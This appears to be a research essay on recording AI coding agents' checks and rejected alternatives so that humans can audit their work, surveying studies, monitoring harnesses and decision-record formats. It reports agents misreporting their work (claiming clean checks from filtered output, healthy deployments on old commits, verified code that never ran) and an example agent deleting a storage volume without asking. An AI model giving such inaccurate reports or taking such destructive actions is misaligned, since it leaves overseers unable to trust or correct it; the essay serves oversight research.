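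To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions, took one report from each session that had any, and kept the 435 reports within the study's scope. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond them. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

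The developers in the dataset are early adopters who work in public and agreed to share their logs, so the rate inside companies could be quite different. Within the sample, 37% is if anything an underestimate, because the total includes reports in which some claims could not be settled.

Yang and colleagues also built a program, FaithDetector, that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the records that preceded it. Its instructions draw on the eleven subtypes. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports:

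| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines missed claims and false alarms in one score, giving faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight. Together, the published rates imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. The same team wrote the categories, labelled the reports and built the detector, so FaithDetector might agree less well with other people's labels.

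Some of FaithDetector's false alarms were matters of judgement. One report stated that `npm install`, a command that installs the packages a project depends on, had created a lock file. The log showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

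A detector of this kind needs records to compare a report with. The researchers could not settle 56 of the admitted claims even with the session transcripts. Better entries about what each check tested would probably have let them settle some of those.

### Real checks, stretched results

In one of the sessions with an admitted false claim, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks the formatting and style of code. The agent's command kept only output lines containing the word "Checked", which left one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean". But that line shows only that Biome ran and changed nothing. Biome can print the same line when it has found errors, and a later run did find a formatting error.

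A log entry reading "formatting check: passed" would have preserved the mistake. The exact command would at least have shown a careful reader that there was a filter, though not what it had removed. The exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends (normally zero for success), may not help either. When a command feeds one program's output into another, a Unix shell by default returns only the last program's exit code, and that program could be the filter.

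The harness receives only what the command prints, so it cannot recover the missing lines. A company can avoid this problem by giving the agent a dedicated tool for each standard check. The harness can then store the complete output and pass the model a shortened version.

In another session, an agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but its output showed that it had tested an older commit (an earlier saved version of the code). Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. A reader could have caught the error if the log had listed the fix's commit identifier next to the one from the health check.

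Sometimes a check passes on the right version but covers too little. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It was supposed to update a pull request (a request to merge a set of changes) that tracked a contributor's copy of the repository, but it had pushed to the main repository. The tests didn't check whether the changes reached the pull request.

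These cases are difficult for reviewers because the usual signs of good work were present. For example, the agent had run the tests. Automated judges can similarly mistake a confident closing message for evidence.

### Completion claims in controlled studies

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build new agents, extend existing ones, or tune working ones to score higher. They compared the final reports on the building and tuning tasks with records of the coding agents' actions, files and test feedback. They counted a report as unsupported only if these records contradicted it, a stricter standard than Yang and colleagues used. The records contradicted 6 of the 42 reports on new agents and 3 of the 19 on tuned ones.

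All nine of these reports were among the 40 that claimed completion, so the records contradicted more than a fifth of that group. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer with limited time should check reports of full success first.

In four of the six contradicted reports on new agents, the coding agent said that code worked or that it had verified it, although the code or path had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. In one of the tuning tasks, GPT-5.5 described improvements to a file, but they existed only in a later version that the selection process had discarded. The delivered file was identical to the one the agent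 had started from.

The extended agents also overstated their results. Of the 33 that the researchers could run, 13 reported at least one outcome that their own logs or files contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change exactly once, but it had never applied the change to the local files. So an entry marked "completed" in an agent's own log doesn't show that the work was done, and someone still has to look at the files.

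A true claim can also mislead. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a series of tasks in small web applications and graded the results with hidden tests. In some runs the project contained a one-page file of rules. With that file present, one agent, Codex CLI, reported the task complete with all tests passing in 11 of its 36 steps. Its own tests had passed in those steps, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

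The cause was a conflict between two of the rules. One required an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request, on any operation a client might retry. The other told agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI added the key to operations even where the task had not mentioned it. The hidden tests never sent a key, so most of them failed. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores moved by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri considers the agent's reading defensible, given the file's text. The 11 steps come from only four projects, in which later steps inherited the first one's mistake, so they do not give a reliable rate.

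Dhuri could confirm from the transcripts that Claude Code and Codex CLI had run their tests before the closing message in all 288 of their steps. "All tests pass" was therefore based on real test runs, but it left out that the agent had written some of those tests itself, to match its own understanding of the task.

An agent's own tests can miss faults even when it has understood the task. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services and tests for them, then measured how many of 46 planted faults different sets of tests caught. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% on average. Tests written by the same model in a fresh session, first from the specification alone and then with the code in view, caught 95.4%. The builder's programs were all correct, and the difference came from subtle behaviour that it had implemented properly but had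 not tested. Tests by GPT-5.5, from another provider, did no better than the builder's own, so in this study a fresh session mattered more than a different model.

### The fields of a check entry

Each of these failures points to something that a log entry would need to contain. Together they give nine fields.

| Field | Failure that shows the need for it | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Condition tested | 225 passing tests did not show that the change had reached the pull request | Whoever defines the check |
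| Object and version | The health check described an older commit | Harness, if the object has an identifier |
| Exact command | A filter removed most of the formatter's output | Harness |
| Raw output | "No fixes applied" became "All clean" | Harness |
| Result | The surviving formatter output did not support a pass | A fixed rule applied to the output |
| Scope covered | The plugin test used a mock client | Whoever defines the check |
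| Time relative to the action | The last edit to a program came after its last test | Harness |
| Who wrote it and who ran it | Codex CLI passed tests that it had written | Harness, from the log of edits and calls |
| What stayed unchecked | Nobody had started the plugin in the real program | Comparison with a list of expected checks |

Yang and colleagues similarly propose that a work report claiming completion should include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. For the plugin, the agent could have reported that start-up with a mock client took 19 milliseconds and that start-up in the real program was still untested. The user would then have known what progress had been made and what to try next. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports help readers make better decisions.

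Separate fields are a better place than free text to record a check and its result, because a reviewer doesn't have to search for them. Dhuri used a pattern-matching program to screen the agents' closing messages for statements such as a request for confirmation before a destructive action. The program found 7 of the 28 messages with such statements that a human reader eventually counted.

The result field needs more values than "passed" and "failed". Here they are for the snapshot check in the server example:

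| Result | Meaning | In the server example |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The output shows that the condition holds | The storage system lists a complete snapshot |
| Failed | The output shows that it does not hold | The list is empty |
| Skipped | Nobody ran the check | The agent deletes the volume without asking |
| Failed to run | The command broke before it could test the condition | The storage system does not respond |
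| Inconclusive | The command ran, but its output does not settle the matter | A snapshot is listed as still in progress |

The assurance report that Sion and April propose for new software can mark each requirement "not verified" and note what the tests did not cover. Splitting that status into "skipped", "failed to run" and "inconclusive" lets the reader know whether to run the check, repair it or find a better test. The formatter's filtered output counts as inconclusive.

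A skipped check leaves no tool call, so the harness can record it only if it has a list of expected checks. The same list limits what goes in the last field. An agent leaves an unlimited number of things unchecked before any action, and a model asked to name them could write whatever made the work look thorough. If the company has listed three conditions for deleting a volume, software can compare the list with the log and enter any that are missing.

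### The snapshot check in full

In the longest log of the server example, the snapshot check took two lines: a question and the answer "yes (taken 23 Feb)". Suppose that the company has listed three conditions for deleting a volume: no machine is using it, a snapshot newer than its last detachment exists, and somebody has confirmed that the snapshot can be restored. With all nine fields, the entry becomes:

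```
14 Apr 02:13:38  check
  condition:     a snapshot of vol-17 exists
  object:        vol-17, as it stood after detachment on 2 Mar
  command:       list_snapshots(volume="vol-17")
  raw output:    snap-0931  vol-17  taken 23 Feb 01:00  complete
  result:        passed
  scope:         existence of a snapshot, not its age or contents
  timing:        29 seconds before delete_volume
  written by:    agent (condition), storage team (tool)
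  run by:        harness, at the agent's request
  not checked:   snapshot newer than last detachment: skipped
                 snapshot can be restored: skipped
```

In the short log, a reader could find the missing week of data only by comparing dates in two entries. Here the reader can see the gap in the last field, even without knowing when anyone last used the volume.

The condition largely determines how useful the entry is. The agent tested whether any snapshot existed, and the check passed. The same raw output would have failed the company's condition on the snapshot's age. Because the entry includes that output and not just "snapshot check: passed", a reviewer can apply the stricter condition months later without access to the storage system.

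The timing field matters most for conditions that can change quickly. A snapshot from February will probably still exist 29 seconds after the agent looks it up, but another program could attach the volume to a machine between the check and the deletion. A log can show how long that interval was, but to avoid deleting a volume that has just been attached, the system has to check again at the moment of deletion and block the action if the volume is in use.

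### Capturing entries in the harness

An agent could write these entries itself, but then they would be no more reliable than its work reports. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, show how software can collect most of the material instead. LEDGER runs alongside an ordinary coding agent, in their prototype OpenAI's Codex, and relies on hooks. A hook is a point at which the harness automatically runs a small extra program. LEDGER uses six of them:

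- when the session starts
- when the user submits a request
- before each tool call
- after each tool call
- when the agent asks for permission
- when the agent stops

At each hook, the harness passes LEDGER a structured message about the event, and LEDGER appends it to a log. The hooks around a tool call supply the exact command, the output and the times. LEDGER also copies the session transcript unchanged, because some tools may bypass the hooks. A conventional program then sorts the transcript into messages, tool calls, results and other types of record. If a row is missing or unrecognised, the program creates a coverage record to mark the gap.

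No model has interpreted the records up to this point. In the next stage, a second model, the tracer, reads them, groups them into steps and phases, and draws labelled links between them. A "checked_by" link connects a change to the step that tested it, and a "supports" link connects evidence to a claim. A reviewer can follow the links from the agent's closing claim back to the original commands and outputs.

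Kim and colleagues tried this on a session in which an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function had to find a shortest path that visits given points in a given order. The agent's first version passed its tests. After that, the agent looked at how the library's existing functions handle a missing point, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. The agent's closing message reported one passing run. LEDGER's graph showed that the first run tested the visiting order and that the later test covered the safeguard, so a reviewer could see which check supported which behaviour.

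The tracer infers the "checked_by" links. Kim and colleagues warn that these links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and keep the underlying records visible so that a reviewer can check the links against them. They present two case studies and do not measure how often the tracer gets a link right. A mistaken link could do the same damage as the "deployed and healthy" report, by linking a change to a passing test that never exercised it.

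A check entry should mark each field as recorded or inferred. Software records the command, output and times, but a scope that a model worked out after the session is an inference and should be labelled as one. Measurements can replace some inferences. Coverage tools, for example, record which lines of a program ran during a test. If a line never ran, the test did not check it, though running a line does not prove that the test would have detected a fault there.

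*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) instead creates the links during the work, so no model has to guess at them later. A developer adds one line above a tool's code, and the tool's inputs and outputs are then saved to a database every time it runs. A wrapper around the language model stores each prompt and response with the model's name and settings. If a tool calls a model, the software links the two records with the relation "was informed by", which comes from W3C PROV, a general standard for describing how data was produced.

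PROV-AGENT requires developers to modify each tool, whereas LEDGER works with an unmodified agent. PROV-AGENT's links also show only that information passed from one step to another. In its published form, a check would appear as an ordinary tool run, so somebody would still have to add the condition and the scope. A preliminary evaluation applied the system to a metal 3D-printing project, in which an agent's decision about one layer affects the next. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

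### When the harness is wrong

When the harness records checks instead of the agent, a bug in the harness can make the record wrong. After their experiment, Sion and April discovered that their harness had called every test function without arguments. Many of the tests needed arguments because they used a standard Python feature that runs one test on several inputs. These tests crashed on every program, including the reference version that the study treated as correct. The researchers had counted 323 tests as invalid because they failed on the reference version, and 282 of those failures were due to this bug.

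The error affected release decisions in the study's simulation, where a rule blocked a program if any test failed. With the most thorough set of tests, the rule blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. When the researchers rescored the same tests with the defect repaired, it still blocked a correct program in 8 runs. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the tests, depending on who had written them, were wrong about what the program should do.

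One of the agents under test helped reveal the problem. When the harness reported failures in the agent's program, the agent replied that each failure came from calling the test functions without their arguments, and it left its code unchanged. A system that dismisses every objection from an agent as an excuse would have missed the problem. The objection was easy to verify because it named a specific, reproducible error.

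Sion and April conclude that a harness should reject evidence it cannot execute instead of reporting it as a failure. That is the purpose of recording "failed to run" as a separate result. Signing the entries would not have helped, because a signature can show that nobody altered a record but not that the record was correct. A better safeguard is to try each check on one case that should pass and one that should fail. The study had a case that should pass, the reference version, and it exposed the bad results, but the researchers initially attributed them to badly written tests.

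Dhuri's study had a harness fault as well. Some of its tasks tempted agents to make forbidden requests, which an optional filter could block. A script error meant that two of the three groups ran only with the filter on. The service's log for those groups contains no forbidden requests, which could easily be mistaken for good behaviour, but the filter's own log shows five runs in which an agent attempted one. Dhuri found the error more than two weeks after the runs ended. A scope field stating that a filter was active would have prevented the misreading.

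Harnesses can lose entries too, and the remaining log may look normal. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested this by deleting tool calls from the records of 48 agent runs. One version of the test removed the first call from each record, and another removed every call. Repeated runs of the same case still matched exactly, because the same calls were missing from each. A file-format check accepted every damaged record. A check for the names of required tools caught the 24 runs in which the task needed tools. Only a comparison with a second record, which other software wrote as each tool finished, caught all 48.

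### Same decision, different checks

A reviewer who doubts an entry can't reliably test it by running the agent again, because the agent will often reach the same decision after different checks. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined repeated runs on invented cases from financial operations. In one task, the agent had to decide whether to repair a faulty data record automatically, quarantine it or refer it to a person. Claude Sonnet 4 handled each of 50 cases three times. All three decisions agreed in 84% of the cases, but the sequence of tools was the same in only 26%.

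One record contained a negative trade price. The agent chose quarantine all three times:

| Run | Tools called, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exception details, earlier fixes, earlier fixes, reference data, escalation to a person |
| 2 | Exception details, reference data, earlier fixes, earlier fixes, earlier fixes |
| 3 | Exception details, reference data, earlier fixes, earlier fixes, earlier fixes |

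In the first run the agent called the tool that alerts a person, and in the other two it did not. Someone who saw only the word "quarantine" would not know that the runs differed. The log did not reliably keep the inputs and outputs of the calls, so it cannot show whether the escalation went through or why the runs diverged. If the software could not find a decision in the agent's answer, it filled in "quarantine", the default for this task, without marking it as a default. Some of the 84% agreement may therefore have come from the software.

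The later *DFAH-Bench* study fixed these problems and used newer models. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 100 cases three times, and 190 of the 200 groups of runs had complete records. Khatchadourian measured, for each case, the share of runs that matched the most common version:

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
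| Names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs per case, the lowest possible score is 33%, so the figures in the last row are not far above the minimum. Some of the variation is harmless, such as a differently worded note to a colleague, which counts as a different input. But some of it changed what the agent learned. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and chose to escalate each time. In the first run, it searched the history of earlier fixes for a phrase that matched nothing. In the other two, it used a different phrase and found an entry on 50 similar cases, all of which had ended in escalation. A log of tool names alone would not show that the agent decided without this precedent in the first run.

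Agents repeated their checks much more reliably when the tools they had to use were fixed. In a separate test, two smaller models each worked through the same 50 cases eight times and had to call the same four tools on every case. For 99 of the 100 pairs of model and case, the decisions, inputs and results were the same in all eight runs. The remaining pair had formatting failures.

To verify a check entry, a reviewer should rerun the recorded command on the recorded version and compare the outputs. Rerunning the agent is not a reliable test, because it may search for something else even if the original entry is accurate. An accurate entry also doesn't show that the agent will make the same check next time. An agent that looked up the snapshot before deleting vol-17 may delete another volume tomorrow without looking for a snapshot, and report both deletions in the same words.

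## Recording the alternatives an agent rejected

A rejected option, unlike a check, usually leaves no output for the harness to store. Designers of buildings and software had a similar problem long before language models existed, and developed several ways to record the options they rejected.

### Design rationale and decision records

A design rationale records why designers made something the way they did. The University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material* points out that if the record includes the options, someone who later finds what looks like a better solution can check whether the designers considered and discarded it or never thought of it. For an agent, this difference affects what needs fixing. If the server agent never thought of deleting old logs, its instructions may need to mention them. If it rejected the idea because of a wrong measurement, somebody should fix the measurement.

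*Argumentation-based Design Rationale* (Stumpf, 1997) compares several notations by applying them to notes that Fred Brooks kept while designing his beach house. The oldest, the issue-based information system (IBIS, 1970), maps a discussion as a network of issues, positions that respond to them, and arguments for or against each position. In the beach house notes, the issue of how to exploit the sea breeze led to that of how to keep the house open to it, which raised the problem of moisture and salt spray. IBIS can also show that one issue replaced another. But it has no separate place for the designers' criteria, so they remain implicit in the arguments.

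In questions, options and criteria (QOC), which MacLean and colleagues introduced in 1991, designers list the options for each question and mark how well each option meets shared criteria. For casement windows, the criteria included the size of the opening and resistance to corrosion. Stumpf points out that QOC records the logic of the argument, not its history. A reader of a QOC chart cannot tell whether the designers thought of an option before or after making their choice.

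In software, a popular way to record a decision is the architecture decision record, a short text file about one important choice. According to *Architecture Decision Record*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, Michael Nygard coined the term in 2011, though decision logs are older. His format, in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), has sections for the title, context, decision, status and consequences, but none for the options considered. The records are meant to help newcomers, who otherwise have to accept or change old decisions blindly. When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

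*The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (Olaf Zimmermann, writing as ZIO, 2022) describes a later template that adds sections for the options considered and the good and bad points of each. The template also has room to record when the team should revisit the decision.

| Format | What it preserves | What a reader may be unable to tell |
|---|---|---|
| IBIS | The issues, positions and arguments in a discussion | Which criteria decided the matter |
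| QOC | The options, compared on shared criteria | When the designers thought of each option |
| Nygard's record | The decision, its context and its consequences | What else the team considered |
| MADR | The options, with arguments for and against | Whether the team took each option seriously |

The last problem is common. *How to create Architectural Decision Records (ADRs)* (ozimmer.ch, 2023) calls it the "Dummy Alternative", an option that could never work, included to make the preferred one look better. In its example, a team justifies choosing PostgreSQL by noting that writing its own database would take time and effort. The team doesn't mention any of the other existing databases it could have used.

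*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) adapts QOC for coding agents. Before writing code, the system asks the programmer yes-or-no questions about the design, with an argument for each answer. It keeps the answers in an editable list and generates tests for each one. In a study with 14 programmers, participants understood the finished code more accurately than when they used an ordinary planning agent. Because the programmer makes the choice, the record of the rejected answer does not depend on a model's account of its own thinking. But the agent still frames the options. In the paper's example, a user building a conference website is asked whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. He also wants to hide authors' names from reviewers, and has to add that as a comment.

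### Where a rejected alternative can come from

When an agent makes the choice itself, evidence about what else it might have done can come from three sources, which support different conclusions.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system held the option during the run, as a sampled candidate, a planner's branch or a proposal that a rule refused | The option existed before the action | Whether there were other options that the system never represented |
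| The model named the option in its text | The model wrote about the option at a certain time | Whether it might have chosen the option, and whether its reason mattered |
| An investigator found the option later by resampling | How often the model chooses the option in that situation | Whether the option came up in the original run |

A log should record the source of each alternative. Otherwise, readers cannot tell a proposal the agent submitted from a remark it added for completeness.

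### Candidates and refused proposals

Some agents generate several candidate actions and select one, and a harness can store the whole set. Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026), in *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, did this with game-playing programs. At selected moments they made several copies of the game state, let the program play on from each, and continued from the most promising one. They recorded each copy's first action, the points it earned and its score, along with which copy won, which leaves little doubt about what the system compared.

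In other systems, one component proposes an action and another supplies the alternatives. *EvoBelief* (2026) includes a prompt for generating a small set of alternatives to an agent's draft action. The alternatives may mention only objects found in the supplied material, and the list may be empty. A separate predictor then evaluates the actions. A log of this process would show that the system had the alternatives before it acted, but not that the model that drafted the action had considered them.

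A refused proposal is stronger evidence of what an agent was prepared to do, because the agent tried to do it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents Agentic Redux, a design that keeps every refused proposal. The working agents each see only part of the system's state and cannot change anything directly. They submit proposals to a meta-agent, which sees the whole state and tests each proposal against a list of invariants (rules that must always hold).

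Sterling illustrates the need for this with two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. The budget covers either purchase, but together they cost $105,000, and neither agent can see what the other is doing. Under Agentic Redux, the meta-agent would approve whichever proposal it considered first and refuse the other. It would log the refusal with the invariant the purchase would have broken. For an approval, it would log the new state and a proof that every invariant still holds. Each decision creates exactly one entry, and nobody can remove entries.

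Sterling formally proves that the design preserves the invariants and records every decision, even if the agents submit faulty or malicious proposals. The proofs do not cover badly chosen rules, which the meta-agent would enforce like any others. The log also covers only what the agents propose, so it would miss the option of asking the administrator if the server agent considered it and dropped it. A refused proposal is one that the agent chose and a rule rejected, so a log should keep such proposals separate from options that the agent itself turned down.

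### Recording decisions when no action follows

Most logs create an entry when something happens, so they have no natural place for a permission that an agent received and never used. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) proposes recording the authorization decision instead of the action. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that one person submitted in August 2026 to the body that develops internet standards, and it has no official standing.

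Under the draft, the component that grants or denies permission signs a record of every decision. It must protect records of denials as carefully as records of approvals, although according to B very few systems keep denials at all. Suppose the server agent had asked for permission to delete old logs, received it, and then deleted vol-17 instead. An ordinary action log might show only the deletion. The decision record would show that deleting the logs was available and that the agent had asked to do it, but not why the agent changed course.

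B wants each record, or the declaration that governs it, to disclose four things:

- whether the signature dates from the decision or from a later retrieval of the record
- what establishes that the decision came before the action, and whether the record's own producer controls that evidence
- whether the component that decides also enforces the decision
- for any deadline, the rule used to calculate it

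Enforcement matters most for rejected options. If an action can happen only through the component that grants permission, a denial means the action did not happen. If the component only advises, the agent may have gone ahead anyway, and a signed denial proves only that the component advised against it. To establish the order of events, B suggests that each approval create an unpredictable single-use value that the action needs to run. An action that used the value must have come after the approval, even if the timestamps are wrong.

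B acknowledges that the scheme does not cover systems that never ask for permission. The scheme covers authorizations, but not the options an agent weighed in its reasoning.

### Options that the model names

Models do not often volunteer the options they ruled out. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small open models questions with several possible answers, each with a short profile. In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, the models named a rejected candidate and a fact missing from its profile in 20.8% of cases. Asking directly for such a statement raised this to 72.5% but hardly changed accuracy, which went from 68.4% to 68.2%.

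In about 32% of the specific rejections, the model's explanation was false because the profile contained the fact that was supposedly missing. The rate was almost the same whether or not the model had been prompted to explain. Software can detect this error without a second model, because the log already contains the text needed to check the explanation.

Rastogi tested whether a model's stated reasons affected its choices by supplying the missing facts. In one case, the model had to say which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile, the model kept its original choice.

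Three models given four options each showed the same effect on average. When only one of the two sentences made the model switch its choice, it was the relevant one 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant one. But the result did not clearly hold for three other models, or for the original three when they had six options. The strongest finding was that the irrelevant sentence made the model switch more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate the model had named than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned. A model's choice may therefore be unusually sensitive to changes in the alternative it names, even when its stated reason for rejecting that alternative is wrong. These were question-answering models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and larger agents may behave differently.

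Rastogi also ran into the parsing problem from the poker study. At first, his program for reading the models' answers sometimes picked the option that the model had just rejected. This happened in 17.1% of the responses where he could determine whether it had, so rejected options need their own field too.

Claims about asking a person deserve particular suspicion. *AgentHabit* (2026) compares how 14 models describe their own habits with what they do on everyday tasks. In 91.4% of their answers to a multiple-choice question, the models said they ask the user questions in both phases of a task, but they did so only 15.9% of the time. They also overstated how often they openly admit mistakes (96.4% claimed, 22.9% observed). The study suggests that some of these answers describe what a good assistant should do rather than what the models do. The server agent's entry about the administrator may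 do the same.

### Resampling from a saved state

An investigator can also find out what else the agent might have done by rerunning the model from the moment of decision. A model's output is normally somewhat random, so the same situation can lead to different actions. Researchers describe this with a policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. For the server agent, the situation consists of the transcript, the list of tools, and the model with its settings.

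If an action has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. An action with probability 0.1 has about a 35% chance of never appearing in 10 samples (0.9¹⁰) and about a 4% chance of never appearing in 30 (0.9³⁰).

| Probability of the action | Missed by 10 samples | Missed by 30 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | under 0.1% | 9 |
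| 0.1 | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 21% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 74% | 299 |

Thirty samples will therefore include most of the likely alternatives to an action but miss most of the rare ones. This makes sampling less useful for safety, because a company may care a great deal about a destructive action that an agent takes once in a hundred runs.

To see the alternatives, the investigator also has to start sampling before the reasoning that led to the decision. If sampling starts after the model has written "I will delete vol-17", nearly every sample will delete vol-17, because agents usually do what they have just said they will do. To find out which action the model would choose next, the investigator needs only the saved transcript, the tool list, the settings and access to the same version of the model, and doesn't have to run any tools. Finding out what would have happened next also requires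 a copy of the server.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, used such copies to train coding agents. They restored a project to an earlier state, made the agent take a different action, let it finish, and compared the test results with those of the original run. They call an environment forkable if a restored copy responds to the same actions in the same way as the original. When the model was almost certain of its action, they did not try alternatives at that step, since it would practically never choose them. An investigator should be equally careful, because forcing the model to act differently always produces an alternative, even if the model was never likely to choose it.

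An agent may often have few rejected alternatives to record. Admoni and colleagues tested two game-playing programs, sampling each seven times at every branching decision. All seven samples began with the same action at 84.9% of these decisions for the stronger program and 15.1% for the weaker one. Neither program is a language model, and an action with a 10% chance of appearing in each sample would be missing from all seven almost half the time. Still, the result shows that one agent may have a single serious option at most decisions while another has several in the same game. A log format that requires a rejected alternative at every step would suit the first agent badly.

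Resampling shows what an agent tends to choose, but not whether the other options would have worked. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, tested that directly. They saved 1,036 decision points from a simulated environment in which agents use tools on a user's behalf. At each point, they ran every type of action that was allowed there, out of four:

- ask the user
- search for information
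- make a change that can be undone
- make a change that cannot be undone

The agent had to take an action of the chosen type for one turn and then continued freely. This gave 3,115 outcomes. Each outcome's score was its success minus weighted penalties for the interaction and for irreversible actions taken without the required permission.

With data like these, a reviewer could tell whether the agent passed over a better type of action. But the scores are unstable. Each came from one run at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. When Liu and colleagues produced the scores three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. The experiment also forced the agent to try every permitted type of action, so it doesn't show which ones the agent had considered.

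### Testing for invented alternatives

The main objection to recording alternatives is that a model required to list some will make up weak ones. People do this too, as the PostgreSQL example shows, and a model can do it even more easily because writing a plausible paragraph takes it almost no effort. The advice on ozimmer.ch to consider at least two options for every issue may be sound for a team choosing a database, but as a rule for an agent's log, it would produce filler whenever the agent had only one serious option.

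The objection has some indirect support. Rastogi showed that a request more than triples the number of stated rejections, about a third of which rest on false complaints. Admoni and colleagues tried five ways of making their program's candidates more varied, including having a language model suggest the opening moves. All five scored lower than ordinary sampling, although there were too few runs to settle any single comparison. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that directly compares the alternatives an agent names with the ones it would have chosen.

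*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) provides part of a method. It recommends recording the options, a recommendation, the rationale, the confidence behind it, and a falsifier, which is a condition that would change the decision. In the paper's example, a team chooses a login method for a mobile app, and the falsifier is that a different method would be better if the team replaced the app with a website. To test a record, a reader who has seen nothing else predicts how a particular change would affect the choice. The model that made the choice then receives the original task twice, once with the change and once without it, and never sees the record. If the reader predicts a switch from the record and the model does not switch, the stated condition may not have affected the original choice.

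To find out whether an agent invents the alternatives it lists, researchers could combine this test with resampling. They would save a few hundred of the agent's decisions and resample each one 100 times, starting before the agent's reasoning and without asking for alternatives. An action with a probability of 0.05 would be missing from all 100 samples less than 1% of the time. In separate runs, they would require the agent to list the options it rejected and its reasons. They could then count how many listed options appear in the samples and how many common actions the lists leave out.

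An agent may have considered an option even if that option never appears among the samples. In the server example, a competent agent may consider deleting the old logs every time and reject the option every time because the logs are too small. So the researchers would also have to remove the stated obstacle, by changing the measured size of the old logs from 45 GB to 200 GB, and sample again.

| Chosen in the original situation | Chosen once the obstacle is gone | Likely interpretation |
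|---|---|---|
| Sometimes | More often | A serious option, and the reason mattered |
| Sometimes | About as often | A serious option, but the reason had little effect |
| Hardly ever | Often | A firm rejection for the stated reason |
| Hardly ever | Hardly ever | Possibly invented, or rejected for a reason the agent did not give |

Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The first is an irrelevant prompt edit of similar size, because any edit can shift a model's choices. The second is a list of alternatives written by a different model that is given only the situation and the chosen action. If that list matches the samples as well as the agent's own list does, the agent's list contains no special information about its decision. This is quite possible, because the models in the CHIVE study were no better than outsiders at predicting their own behaviour.

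Until someone runs such an experiment, a sensible precaution is to let the agent answer that it had no alternatives, as the prompt in *EvoBelief* does, because an empty field is more informative to a reviewer than a dummy option.

### The alternatives entry for the deleted volume

One of Lumbroso's cases also concerns disk space. He maintains a tool that frees space on machines that build and test software. The tool can delete the swap file, disk space that a machine uses when it runs out of memory, but this can cause crashes that are hard to trace. One user needed "a couple of days" to find the cause. The decision record sets out four options and the conclusion that the tool should keep the swap file by default.

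An early draft also recommended turning off another deletion by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that this deletion had been off since 2022. Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation but left it in the record, marked as wrong. Later readers can see what the project nearly decided and which check prevented it. The case involves his own project, and he does not claim that the format caused anyone to catch the error.

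For the server agent, the two rejected options could look like this:

```
14 Apr 02:14:02  rejected alternatives
  option:         delete logs older than 90 days
  available:      yes (agent has permission)
  source:         named by agent before the action
  reason:         frees too little
  evidence:       check at 02:13:44 (45 GB; about 140 GB needed)
  reconsider if:  old logs exceed 140 GB, or the usage
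                  target rises to 95%

  option:         ask the on-call administrator
  available:      yes (agent can send messages)
  source:         named by agent before the action
  reason:         "no reply likely before morning"
  evidence:       none
  reconsider if:  the roster shows someone on duty, or the
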